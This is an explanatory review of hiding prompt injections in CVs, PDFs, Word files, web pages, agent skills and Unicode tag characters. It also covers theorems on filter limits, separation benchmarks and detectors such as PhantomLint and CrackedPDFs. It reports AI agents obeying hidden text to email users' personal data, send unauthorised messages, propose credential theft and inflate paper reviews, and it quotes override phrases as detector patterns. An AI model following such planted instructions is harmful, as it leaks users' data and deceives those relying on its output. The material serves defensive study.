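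Their proof about harmful messages also assumes a recipient that carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues warn that an agent reading documents doesn't automatically fit that description. The recruiter's model doesn't, because it reads a CV of limited length, writes a limited reply and stops. In principle, the employer could therefore learn a lot about a suspicious CV by running the same model on it many times with the tools disconnected and observing what it does. That would take a lot of computation, and the amount of computation needed is central to the best-known theorem about filtering prompts.

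### Filters that run faster than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines a filter that screens prompts before they reach a model nobody fully trusts. The filter's designers can send the model test prompts but can't see the model's internals. The filter has to let ordinary prompts through and run faster than the model.

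The main theorem, stated informally, applies to any source of innocent prompts with enough variety. For each such source, there is a model and a source of hostile prompts, about as quick to run as the innocent source, that can induce the model to produce harmful output. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell these hostile prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist.

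A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, even for someone with many computers working in parallel. In the classic version, the maker multiplies two large primes *p* and *q* to get *n*, picks a number *r*, and asks for

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

The solver has to square *r*, then keep squaring the result, *t* times in a row. The maker knows *p* and *q*, and can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2^*t* modulo (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). Cryptographers take seriously the assumption that solvers have no shortcut of their own, but nobody has proved it. The attacker sets *t* so that the model has enough time to solve the puzzle but the filter does not.

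The attacker then encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's answer as the key, and hides both the puzzle and the encrypted request in the wording of an ordinary-looking prompt. A program that writes ordinary prompts makes many random choices, such as whether to write "led" or "managed". The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits, so the attacker can use them to make those choices. The model in the proof recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without time for *t* squarings can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

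No commercial LLM collects bits from the synonyms in a CV and then squares a huge number millions of times, as this model does. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, and the theorem establishes only that some such models exist, so it can't show that a filter for any particular commercial model must fail. They reply that contrived weaknesses have caused real losses before, citing a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, in which thieves stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw regarded as a theoretical edge case. That example is a reason to take the result seriously, but it isn't evidence about today's models.

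The paper is also about misuse by users, such as someone asking how to build a bomb, which matters for its assumption that the filter is weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues defend this assumption by asking why anyone with a trustworthy filter as capable as the model would still use the untrusted model. That makes sense for misuse, but an employer worried about hidden instructions in CVs could pay to run a second copy of the same model, without tools, as the filter. The main theorem doesn't exclude this. The copy might also obey the hidden instructions, but that is a different problem from being too slow to find them.

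Ball and colleagues also prove versions of the result that hold against much more powerful filters, including filters that run for longer than the model. These versions require the model to share a secret key with the attacker or publish a key that the attacker can use. Either arrangement amounts to a back door, which is even further from the case of the CV.

The difference in computing power also exists in practice, because an antivirus engine has to scan many files quickly, while an LLM spends far more computation on the same text. Without any number theory, an attacker can hide an instruction in any form that the model can decode and the engine can't, such as another language or a simple cipher.

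### A proof about the model itself

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask whether the model itself could separate instructions from data. An LLM first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. In a standard model, the word "approve" gets the same embedding whether the employer or the applicant wrote it. Pant and colleagues assume that text from both then passes through the same computation, which also determines refusals and tool calls, and that no unforgeable label records who wrote what.

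Their argument combines three results. One concerns provenance, meaning who wrote a piece of text. If someone sees only the model's internal numbers and has to guess whether they came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

*P* = ½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of numbers and 1 if the distributions never overlap. Perfect guessing is possible only when there is no overlap.

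Another result is that untrusted text always enters the computation that produces an LLM's output. The model computes each new token from a weighted sum over earlier ones, including the applicant's words, and it must give those words some weight to read the CV.

The remaining result is about training. People can write the same request in endless ways, but developers can train a model on only finitely many of them, so good behaviour on those examples doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

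Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee a property they call Semantic-Faithful Control. A model has this property if two pieces of untrusted text with the same meaning always lead to the same refusals, tool calls and other controlled actions, whatever their encoding. They then conclude that these models cannot be perfectly protected from prompt injection.

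The proof doesn't support all of this. The provenance formula is standard, but it is easiest to apply to single tokens, and nobody can tell who wrote an isolated "the", while a whole page is much easier to attribute. For the model's later internal states, which reflect the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume that the distributions overlap. Their evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, where a statistical distance between the two kinds of text rose from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.91 at layer 8 and fell to 0.76 at the last. But that distance can take values like these even when two distributions don't overlap at all, so the measurements don't establish that these do.

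The proof shows that finite training alone can't guarantee consistent behaviour, but its last step also goes too far. Pant and colleagues write that consistency "fails" for some pair of inputs. That doesn't follow, since a model can behave correctly on an input that nobody tested. For example, a model of exactly this type that refused every request would be useless but perfectly consistent.

A more serious problem is that Semantic-Faithful Control differs from resistance to prompt injection. A model that obeyed every hidden command, whatever its form, would have the property, while one that became more cautious when somebody encoded a harmless request would lack it, even though no attack had succeeded. Even a flawless proof about this property therefore wouldn't establish the conclusion about prompt injection.

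Pant and colleagues also tried five known injection techniques on two small models, and neither model obeyed any of them. The attacks changed the length and wording of the replies, but the researchers accept that this is not a violation under the strict form of their definition. They cite better evidence from earlier work by others, which found that adding certain meaningless strings of text to a harmful request can make a model comply when it would otherwise refuse.

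Their claim is in any case about *perfect* prevention, so a defence that failed once in a billion attempts would count as a failure. They also exclude systems in which separate software decides on tool calls. Amer and colleagues prove that, in such systems, a monitor that sees every action and can stop it can exactly enforce a ban on a specified list of actions. Like other limits on a model's privileges, such a ban would protect a candidate's status but not the score.

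### Measuring the separation

Researchers have also measured how often models confuse instructions with data. The main test, called SEP, uses 9,160 pairs, each made up of a task and the data for it. The tester inserts an unrelated instruction, called a probe, either among the instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it carries out the probe when it is among the instructions and ignores it when it is in the data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study that introduced SEP found that none of the models it covered reliably separated instructions from data, and that neither better prompts nor further training solved the problem.

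Their proposed remedy, ASIDE, applies a fixed rotation to the embedding of every token in the data, so "approve" in a CV starts out as different numbers from "approve" in the employer's instructions. The software labels each token as instruction or data, and an applicant can't forge the label by typing something. ASIDE raised the SEP scores of six small open models by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over ordinary versions that already had markers around the data. It also reduced the average success rate of attacks from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another.

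Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an example of the separation their theorem calls for, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Yet more than a quarter of the attacks in that last benchmark still worked. ASIDE's rotation records where each token came from, but the model still has to learn to use this information.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training a model to rank instructions by their source. On SEP, the trained versions were still vulnerable 11.8% to 13.9% of the time, about a fivefold improvement. A model that refused everything would never carry out a probe, and so would appear to separate instructions from data perfectly. The evaluation therefore also checked for substantive answers, which the trained versions gave more than 94% of the time.

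Some of the remaining failures in tests like this may be scoring errors. SEP counts a model as having obeyed the probe if its reply contains a telltale word. *SecOPD* (2026) points out that the match may be part of a longer word, or that the model may be quoting the inserted instruction without following it, so it uses an LLM to judge the replies.

The probes are also harmless instructions that researchers wrote in advance. An attacker who can keep revising a prompt may do much better than these averages. Results from small open models don't show how well the largest commercial models do.

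### One instruction in many wordings

Damianakis and Psounis (2026) begin *SoK*, a survey of how people construct prompt injections, by calculating that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 texts of 50 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but those that make sense still far outnumber what a defender could list, and an attacker can always add another clause.

Cohen described an "evolutionary" virus that inserted random statements between its own as it spread, so its copies differed. He also proved that no procedure can always determine whether two such variants do the same thing. Hidden prompts are even harder to match because they don't have to be valid code.

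Attackers use far fewer methods than wordings. Damianakis and Psounis collected 444,498 distinct attack instructions from twenty public datasets and developed a classification, PIAtlas, with six classes, 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Each class covers one thing an attacker can change: how the text gives the instruction, where it seems to come from, how readable it is to a checker, what reason it offers for complying, what situation it describes, or what form of reply it demands. Of the 4,663 attack templates they classified from standard benchmarks, 77% used only one or two classes. They call the six classes a heuristic, but none of the 1,488 categories in 44 earlier schemes required a seventh.

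This helps people who test systems or train semantic detectors, which judge what a text means, because they can make sure they cover every class. It helps people who write pattern rules much less, since each rule still has to match particular words or characters.

Benchmarks can also mislead defenders about which attack methods to expect. Damianakis and Psounis classified 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people attacked an email assistant protected by several defences. Obfuscation, which makes an instruction harder for a checker to read, appeared in 69% of the contest templates, compared with 5% of the benchmark templates. Text that imitated a trusted source appeared in 76%, compared with 35%. Across this contest and one other, only about 2% of distinct submissions achieved their goal.

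### One wording with two meanings

Conversely, the same words can be an attack in one file and harmless in another, as with the security consultant whose CV quotes a stock injection phrase. A detector that reads the whole file is more likely than a pattern rule to classify the CV correctly, because the surrounding text shows that the phrase is a quotation.

Reading the whole file isn't always enough to tell whether it is an attack. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email in which someone requests a travel refund and writes that the head of department has approved it. An agent handling refunds should go ahead if that is true, but the same email, word for word, is an attack if it is false.

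One test of this kind of case used 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. In one version, the sender claimed that the reader's AI assistant was already authorised to act, and in the other the sender made a neutral request. Two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test was deliberately hard, because the emails contained none of the stock phrases that such detectors learn to recognise. But even a better detector would have lacked necessary information, because the detectors were given only the email, and whether the assistant should send a reply depended on what the user had asked it to do.

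Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove a short theorem about this. If an agent has exactly the same information in an honest case and in an attack, it must act with the same probability *p* in both. It then wrongly carries out the attack with probability *p* and wrongly blocks the honest request with probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. The theorem depends on the premise that the two cases look identical to the agent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they haven't shown that such pairs exist in every deployment, and that further checks can tell the cases apart. In the refund example, the agent could look up the approval in the company's own records.

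Their experiments suggest that convincing false claims are not hard to produce. In 150 scenarios, an automated attacker repeatedly revised an email to get an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send a message the user hadn't authorised. It succeeded in 96.7% of them, while the original emails succeeded in 0.67%. The most common method was to make an authorisation look as though the user had written it. The best of these emails also worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, without further changes. The newer models that have since replaced all three may do better, but a model that can't check who wrote a message can still get the author wrong.

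A hidden prompt can be easier to detect than these emails because someone with a genuine approval has little reason to write it in white text on a white page.

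## How a file shows people one text and the machine another

The best-known way to hide a prompt is white text on a white page. A PDF can also hold text outside the edge of the page, or show a reader one word while text extraction returns another. Word files, web pages and images have their own versions of these methods. Each method leaves some trace in the file, but the software that prepares text for a model often discards it.

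### Two ways of reading a PDF

A PDF's drawing instructions represent each character as a number. To display the page, a viewer looks up the number in the font and draws the matching shape, called a glyph. To extract the text, software may look up the same number in a different table that gives its letter. Normally the glyph and the letter match, so a number that draws an R also extracts as an R. But the PDF standard doesn't require this, as Liu and Ming (2026) explain in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*.

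The second table is useful because some fonts number their characters in their own way. Without it, nobody could reliably search a document that uses such a font or copy a sentence from it.

Liu and Ming generated many small variants of PDFs, ran them through several programs and looked for differences between the page and the extracted text. They confirmed 25 ways to produce a mismatch. In 11 of them, the file contains text that nobody can see. In the other 14, everything is visible, but extraction can return different characters or put them in a different order.

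### Text that is in the file but not on the page

The table below lists the main ways to hide text in a PDF. The last column shows how many of the ten PDF tools Liu and Ming tested returned the hidden text. With each method, a person sees a normal page, but the model gets the hidden text as an ordinary sentence if the tool returns it.

| Method | Why a person doesn't see the text | Trace in the file | Tools that extracted it |
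|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible render mode | A setting tells the viewer to draw neither the outline nor the inside of the letters | The setting | 9 of 10 |
| Background colour | The letters match the page | The colour command | 9 of 10 |
| Tiny text | The letters are too small to read | A font size near zero | 10 of 10 |
| Transparent text | The letters have no opacity | The opacity setting | 10 of 10 |
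| Covered text | A shape or picture lies on top | The order of the drawing commands | 9 of 10 |
| Off-page text | The letters lie outside the visible page | The coordinates | 3 of 10 |
| Switched-off layer | The viewer doesn't display that layer | The layer's visibility setting | 6 of 10 |

Software differs in whether it reads text placed off the page. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, found that ChatGPT could read text outside a page's outer boundary and text in a switched-off layer, while pdftotext, a common extraction tool, left both out. An employer could therefore check a CV with pdftotext, find nothing wrong, and still pass a hidden instruction to the model.

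Annotations, such as sticky notes on a draft, are separate objects in the file. A viewer may show a note in full, as a small icon or not at all, and some extraction programs collect its text while others skip it. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) list annotations among the places where an attacker can put an instruction, and warn that converting a PDF to plain text can discard the colours, coordinates and other traces in the table. A filter that runs after the conversion may receive the applicant's sentence with no sign that it was white, so some detectors inspect the PDF itself.

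### Visible words that extract as other words

A search for invisible text won't find a prompt if every character is on display. One way to arrange this is to alter the font. In TrueType, a common font standard, a font finds the glyph for a character with a simple sum, which Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*:

glyph index = character code + offset

A font file stores the offset a viewer uses to find each character's shape. If someone changes the offset for "3", the viewer can draw an "a" while text extraction still returns "3". With enough of these changes, extraction can return an instruction from a line that looks harmless on the page. The changes leave a mismatch between a character's code and its shape, which software can detect only by checking the shape.

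An attacker can also leave the glyphs unchanged and alter the table used to extract text. After this change, seven of the ten tools Liu and Ming tested returned the wrong text, as did all six extraction programs they tested separately. Another PDF feature, originally meant to help with accessibility and copying, lets an author attach replacement text to a passage. In Liu and Ming's illustration, the page shows "SAFE" but the extracted text is "FRAUD". A tool can easily find the replacement in the file if it checks for one.

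People and machines can also read the same characters in a different order. *Complete Evasion, Zero Modification* (2025) describes how a PDF can store characters in a scrambled order but still position each one correctly on the page. A tool that extracts the characters in their stored order gets nonsense, and the paper used this method to defeat detectors of AI-written text.

The font method is older than today's LLMs. In *PDF Mirage*, Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) used it against three kinds of service that relied on extracted text. The first was the system that the INFOCOM conference used to match papers with reviewers, which they rebuilt using 114 reviewers and 2,094 of their publications. In tests on 100 other papers, they replaced frequent words in a submission with a chosen reviewer's favourite terms and used special fonts to keep the page looking the same. This let an author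 steer a paper to that reviewer.

Next, the researchers took ten published papers and replaced part of the underlying text with gibberish that still displayed as the original. Turnitin, a plagiarism checker, then found little overlap with existing work. The researchers aimed for a similarity score of 5% to 15% because a score of zero would have looked suspicious. They also gave search engines five PDFs whose displayed text differed from the text a machine would extract. Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo accepted the false content, but the attack failed on Google. An extended version of the work, *Content Subversion Against 1 Information-Based Systems* by Xiong et al. (2025), lists Google among the affected search engines.

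Markwood and colleagues needed about 84 altered fonts to disguise a whole document, because one hidden letter may need to look like several different letters. Their proposed check draws each distinct character that a document uses in each font and tests whether it looks like the letter that software extracts. This requires examining 100 to 2,000 characters instead of the 50,000 to 75,000 in a long document.

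### When the disguised text is an instruction

Unlike the services in the 2017 study, LLMs can follow instructions, and Xiong and colleagues used altered fonts to hide instructions for them. In the first of two experiments, a model read a web page or PDF containing a hidden instruction to promote a company's slogan or a political view. The slogan instruction worked 70% of the time in PDFs and 47% in web pages, while the political one worked 63% of the time in PDFs and 20% in web pages. A single copy of the instruction succeeded 10% of the time, and several copies succeeded up to 50% of the time.

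The second experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet with permission to send email through Gmail. The user had mentioned personal data earlier in the conversation, and an uploaded document contained instructions to send that data to the attacker. Each result came from 60 tests. A blunt request obtained ages in 67% of cases and phone numbers in 43%, but never a US Social Security number. Presenting the request as a routine task, such as making a backup, obtained Social Security numbers in 20% of cases and credit card numbers in 30%. The regression by Xiong and colleagues found a clear effect only for the sensitivity of the data, although they call the wording decisive.

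They also suggest that newer models may be more vulnerable, because GPT-4.1 did worst among six models from two companies. That sample is small, and all six models are now old. The success rates reflect how readily the models obey instructions more than they reflect the fonts, since an altered font changes only what people see and software still extracts the instruction as plain text.

The team scanned the altered fonts with 60 antivirus products, including those of Kaspersky, Microsoft and McAfee, and none flagged them. The team calls this a blind spot, which is fair, though the scan results were again correct because the fonts contained no malware.

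In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 12 models, including GPT-5.4, using 898 papers submitted to AI conferences. The page displayed ordinary text such as "copyright information", but software extracted it as an instruction to write only a positive review. In a substantial fraction of cases, this instruction raised a low-scoring paper to a rating typical of accepted ones, though the effect varied sharply between model families.

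### What commercial services pass on

Liu and Ming's results suggest that a model given both the text of a PDF and pictures of its pages often fails to detect that the two disagree. In March 2026, they sent test documents to seven commercial services and asked for a summary or a short answer. Every service repeated text that wasn't on the page, ranging from 12 of the 25 methods for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4.

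A method counted as successful if it worked at least once in ten tries, but most successful methods worked at least eight times. When Liu and Ming removed the hidden constructions and ran the same tasks 1,260 times, no model produced the false text. The hidden text contained false claims rather than commands, so the experiment shows that the models received the text and treated it as true, but not whether they would have followed a hidden instruction.

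The number of methods a model was exposed to depended more on the software around it than on the model itself. Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, three Anthropic models of very different ability, were exposed to the same 15 methods. GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 through OpenAI's own interface but 17 through Microsoft's Azure service.

The best protection was to have the model read pictures of the pages without the extracted text. Gemini 3's web chat seemed to work this way, and it repeated none of the 25 false texts in documents of up to 80 pages. But when Liu and Ming put the test page at the end of a 120-page document, 21 of the 25 worked. The service gave the user no notice of a change, but they suspect it switched to text extraction to save money on long files.

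OneOffTech's *Ultraviolet* (2026) describes a test of 13 configurations of extraction software on one PDF containing seven kinds of hidden or misleading text. Only one, LLMWhisperer, kept all seven out of its output without special settings. OneOffTech thinks the cloud services that resist such text probably turn the page into an image and read the words from that.

### Word files, web pages and Markdown

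A Word file records the colour and size of its text, so a white sentence is easy to find. A reader sees a blank space, but can reveal the sentence by selecting the whole document and changing the text to black. The model may not receive this formatting. Microsoft's Copilot drops colour and font size before it processes a document, according to Joos (2026) in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, so the hidden sentence looks like all the others when it reaches the model. The attack Joos describes used eight-point type, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, so a rule that looked only for microscopic print would have missed it.

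Web pages offer more places to hide text because their source code contains much that a browser never displays. A programmer can leave a comment in the code, switch off the display of a paragraph or position it thousands of pixels to the left of the screen. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) adds image descriptions and screen-reader labels to the list. Both typically survive when software prepares a page for an LLM. In each case a visitor sees a normal page, but the model receives the instruction if the software passes on the source or extracts text from the hidden parts. Anyone who opens the source can read the whole instruction.

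Markdown, a simple way of formatting plain text, creates the same problem for agents. People often use it to write agent skills, which are packages of instructions that tell an AI agent how to do a task. A website may display a skill as a formatted page without its comments, while the agent loads the raw file, comments included.

In *When Skills Lie*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) added a hidden comment to a skill for formatting code. The comment contained instructions to list the computer's environment variables, which often contain passwords, to read credential files and to send data to an outside address. The researchers then asked two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air, to format some code. Both models named tools needed for those actions when the skill included the comment, but neither did with the original skill. In a third condition, the researchers told the models to treat skills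 as untrusted and also blocked sensitive actions in the surrounding software. Neither model proposed the harmful actions, and both said they would ignore the suspicious instructions.

Wang and colleagues report a single yes or no for each model in each condition, so their study shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works. They also counted an attack as successful if the output named one of the tools, even if nothing ran. Software can remove HTML comments before an agent loads a skill, which would stop this particular method without analyzing their meaning.

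### Invisible characters and text in images

Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to the characters of the world's writing systems, includes some invisible characters. One group, called tag characters, has a counterpart for every English letter, digit and common punctuation mark. In an example from Trend Micro, a security company, a person sees only a question about the capital of France. The model also receives tag characters after the question, which spell out a request to print an insult instead of the answer.

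Trend Micro tested this on seven models that are now old. Success rates ranged from 87.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 3% for Mixtral 8x7B. All the percentages are multiples of 1/32, so each may come from as few as 32 attempts. The company reports that its product cut every rate to zero, but it doesn't say how many harmless prompts the product blocked.

Tag characters remain detectable after someone pastes the text into a plain-text file. White text loses its color there, but an invisible character keeps its Unicode number, so a short program can find it without judging what the text means. Removing every invisible character would damage legitimate text, because Persian and several Indian scripts use some of them to control how letters join, and some emoji depend on them too.

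If a PDF contains a sentence as a picture, people can read it, but the file stores it only as pixels, so ordinary extraction returns no text. The model can still read the sentence if it receives an image of the page, or if the software uses optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text into characters.

Giving a model only pictures of the pages removes most of the mismatch between what it and a person see in a PDF, but the model may still read text that the person can't see. Murray found that Tesseract, a widely used OCR program, could read nearly white letters on a white background. Each colour value differed by one step out of 255, which is too small a difference for human eyes to see.

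### Two documents in one file

Different programs can even read the same file as different documents. A PDF viewer normally starts at the end of the file, where a pointer leads to an index of the contents. When someone edits a PDF, the program may add the changes and a new index at the end, so a normal PDF can have several indexes. In *Concatenated PDFs*, Lam describes what happened when researchers at OPSWAT joined two complete PDFs into one file. OPSWAT sells products that clean files by taking them apart and rebuilding them, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

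In one test, the first document had an instruction to draw a rectangle and the second had an instruction to draw a circle. Adobe Reader and Chrome showed the second document, while Microsoft Word and the preview in Teams showed the first. Among the AI services, GPT read the rectangle instruction, while Gemini and Claude read the circle instruction.

For the antivirus test, OPSWAT used a PDF with phishing content and malicious links, which 8 of 34 engines flagged. When the researchers put a blank PDF in front of it, only 5 engines flagged the joined file, although Adobe Reader still displayed the phishing page. Lam thinks the three engines that stopped flagging it probably read only the blank document.

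That was a real failure, unlike the clean verdict on a CV with a hidden sentence, because these engines had already recognised the phishing file. But the test covered only one file, which 26 engines had missed even before the change. The file contained phishing links and no prompt, so the drop from eight to five doesn't measure how well antivirus engines detect hidden prompts. Lam suggests that an attacker could put a prompt in the first document, where some AI systems would read it and most people wouldn't, but doesn't report testing this.

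### Harmless hidden text

Many ordinary files contain text that readers don't normally see. When an office scans a paper contract, OCR software often places an invisible copy of the words over the image so that people can search the document. OneOffTech notes that watermarks can also use transparent text. Documents made for blind readers contain descriptions of images and labels for headings. Even an honest CV may contain a hidden copy of its contents, because the European Union's Europass service stores a machine-readable version inside the PDF so that its online editor can reload it.

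To measure how often ordinary files would set off an alarm, Liu and Ming wrote a scanner for the structures behind their 25 methods and ran it on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers. It found signs of hidden text in 0.48% of the web files and 0.11% of the papers. Those rates are low, but a company that receives 100,000 similar web files would have about 480 to check.

The scanner raised far more warnings about fonts, flagging 6.81% of the academic papers because their fonts lacked a reliable table for extracting text. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of these warnings by hand and found that all were harmless. Most came from TeX, the typesetting software many scientists use. They recommend using the scanner to choose files for a closer look, not to block them.

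Intent can be hard to judge even when the hidden text is an instruction to an AI. Murray found a research paper with a hidden note asking any AI reviewer to include the phrase "methodically considered" in its review. According to the note, this would help the authors detect ethics violations, presumably by reviewers who had used an LLM to write their reviews. A tool that compared the visible page with the extracted text would correctly report a hidden instruction, but an editor would still have to decide whether it was meant to manipulate the review or to catch reviewers using an LLM.

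## Experiments on detecting hidden prompts in documents

Several researchers have tested whether detectors do better when they use both the words in a file and the way the file draws them. Extracted text doesn't show whether a sentence was black or white on the page, and a PDF's structure doesn't show what instructions a hidden sentence contains.

### Matched files with and without an attack

The most controlled test uses CrackedPDFs, a benchmark that Thienpreecha and Subramanian published in July 2026. It contains 29,322 PDFs generated from 4,983 base documents. Of the PDFs, 9,774 contain a hidden instruction. The other 19,548 are harmless and include look-alikes made from the same base documents as the injected files.

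A program called PDFAutoGen generated single-page base documents from fourteen templates, such as a lecture handout, a status report, an invoice or a syllabus. It took sentences from banks of prepared text and varied the paper size, margins, fonts and columns. Another program then copied a page and added drawing commands for a hidden instruction, such as an order to send out data or slant a summary. The hiding methods included white lettering, tiny type and placement off the page. Some files used more elaborate methods, such as splitting the instruction into pieces or spelling it out as an acrostic. Thienpreecha and Subramanian checked that raw text extraction returned the hidden text and that the page still looked harmless when rendered.

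The look-alikes make the test harder. If every altered file contained an attack, a detector could score well just by recognising that a program had altered the file. Because the test also includes a harmless altered version of the same document, the detector has to find something specific to the attack.

The researchers kept all versions of a base document in the same split, so no detector could be trained on one version and tested on another. They used 23,766 files for training, 2,637 for validation and 2,919 for testing. Of the test files, 973 contained an injection.

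| Detector | What it used | F1 on the test files |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | Extracted text | 0.390 |
| Logistic regression | Structure | 0.502 |
| Rule baseline | Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| XGBoost | Structure | 0.651 |
| Hybrid detector | Structure and cleaned text | 0.960 |
| Word-frequency model | Extracted text | 1.000 (rejected) |

Prompt Guard is Meta's ready-made classifier for prompt injection. Logistic regression adds up weighted features of a file, while XGBoost combines many small decision trees. Here the last two used only structural features, such as how many pieces of text were white, tiny or off the page, and not the words themselves.

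### Working out the score

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged files that really contain an injection, with recall, the share of injected files that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only if both are high. The hybrid detector correctly flagged 971 injected files (true positives), missed 2 (false negatives) and wrongly flagged 78 harmless files (false positives). That gives:

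precision = 971 / (971 + 78) = 0.9256

recall = 971 / (971 + 2) = 0.9979

F1 = 2 × 0.9256 × 0.9979 / (0.9256 + 0.9979) = 0.960

One test file in three contained an injection, so a program that flagged every file would have a recall of 1, a precision of one third and an F1 of 0.500. Logistic regression did no better, with an F1 of 0.502. It scored 0.499 when the researchers retrained it on randomly shuffled labels, so it had learned almost nothing from the real ones. In the same check, XGBoost fell from 0.651 to 0.497 and the hybrid from 0.960 to 0.500, so both had found a real pattern.

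Prompt Guard scored below the program that flags everything, but it would be more useful in practice because most of its alarms were right. Its F1 and recall imply a precision of about 0.86. However, it caught only about 245 of the 973 injected files, a recall of 0.252.

The hybrid made 80 errors in the whole test. It was right 95.9% of the time on the 973 injected files and their 973 look-alikes, which works out to about 80 errors, so nearly all its false alarms must have been look-alikes. It flagged about 8% of the look-alikes and almost none of the other harmless files.

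The hybrid scored the injected file higher than its harmless look-alike in all 973 pairs. An employer can't use this result directly, because a CV arrives without a look-alike to compare it with. The employer has to choose a cutoff and flag every file that scores above it, and some look-alikes scored above the cutoff used in the test.

Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If 1% of 10,000 incoming files contained a hidden instruction and the detector's error rates stayed the same, it would catch essentially all 100 attacks but wrongly flag about 400 harmless files. Only one alarm in five would be correct, and F1 would fall to about 0.33. Only about one in 1,400 of the CVs that Zhang and colleagues searched contained a hidden instruction, and at that rate fewer than one alarm in fifty would be correct. Both calculations probably overstate the share of false alarms in an ordinary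 office, because half of the harmless test files were look-alikes and few real PDFs resemble them.

### Why the perfect score didn't count

The word-frequency model used TF-IDF, a standard method that gives a word more weight if it appears often in one document but rarely in the others. The model classified every test file correctly. Thienpreecha and Subramanian then looked at which words it relied on.

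The researchers had wrapped each hidden instruction in a fixed marker with a message identifier so that they could check their own files. The model gave some of its heaviest weights to words from these wrappers and to other phrases from the synthetic data. It had learned to recognise the benchmark's own labels, which no real attacker would include, so the researchers did not count its result. They removed the markers from the hybrid model's input text, and an audit found no trace of them in that model.

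This was the right decision, but it leaves a gap in the evidence. The hybrid trained on more than 23,000 files from the same generator as the test files, while Prompt Guard, a general-purpose product, had no such training. The difference between 0.390 and 0.960 therefore reflects both access to the file's structure and training on very similar attacks. A text-only model trained on the cleaned text would have separated these two effects, but the study doesn't report one. The researchers also split the files by base document rather than by hidden message, so the hybrid may have been trained on some of the test's wording.

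Tests on attack types held out from training partly show how much this familiarity helped. The hybrid did well on several types but failed on acrostics, which spell out a message in, for example, the first letters of successive lines. It ranked the injected file above its look-alike in only 42.4% of pairs, while random guessing would average 50%. It may have failed because an acrostic contains no suspicious phrase that the text features could capture.

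The detector also had trouble with microglyphs, another method of concealing a message. It ranked every pair correctly, but its F1 was low when the researchers compared these attacks with all the harmless test files. This may be partly because a few dozen false alarms lower F1 much more for one small family of attacks than for a set of 973. The benchmark tests only whether a detector finds the hidden text, not whether an LLM would decode an acrostic and obey it.

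### Comparing the text with the page

PhantomLint, which Murray published in August 2025, takes a more direct approach. Instead of learning what attacks look like, it checks whether suspicious words are visible on the page:

1. It divides the document into blocks of text and searches each block for wording close to a list of ten phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions" and "this candidate is well qualified".
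2. If it finds a match, it draws the part of the page that the block occupies and reads the picture with OCR.
3. It lists the words that are in the extracted text but missing from the picture.
4. It reports a hidden prompt if those missing words overlap with the suspicious ones.

The search in step 1 uses a small language model to measure similarity, so the wording doesn't have to match exactly. Step 2 is limited to the smallest possible area because the same words may be visible elsewhere. If a page quotes an injection in one paragraph and hides a copy in another, OCR of the whole page would find the visible quotation and make the hidden copy seem harmless.

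PhantomLint doesn't need a separate rule for each way of hiding text, because white letters, covered letters and letters in a blank font all extract as words that OCR can't find. Murray still had to account for some features of PDFs, so the tool switches on any hidden layers and enlarges the page area to include text beyond the edge before reading the file. It also blurs low-contrast areas so that OCR doesn't read lettering too faint for a person to see.

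Murray tested the tool on 3,402 documents in three groups. It found every hidden prompt in 26 synthetic PDFs and web pages covering the main hiding methods. It also found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that had one, mostly CVs and research papers. Another six real documents displayed an LLM prompt openly, and the tool correctly did not flag any of them. Six is a small sample, but these are the documents that a text-only detector can't distinguish from the 113 with hidden prompts.

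The remaining documents were 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. PhantomLint flagged three, or 0.092%, and all three were false alarms. In two, OCR misread non-English letters near a suspicious phrase, and in the third it had trouble reading a passage deliberately set in very small type.

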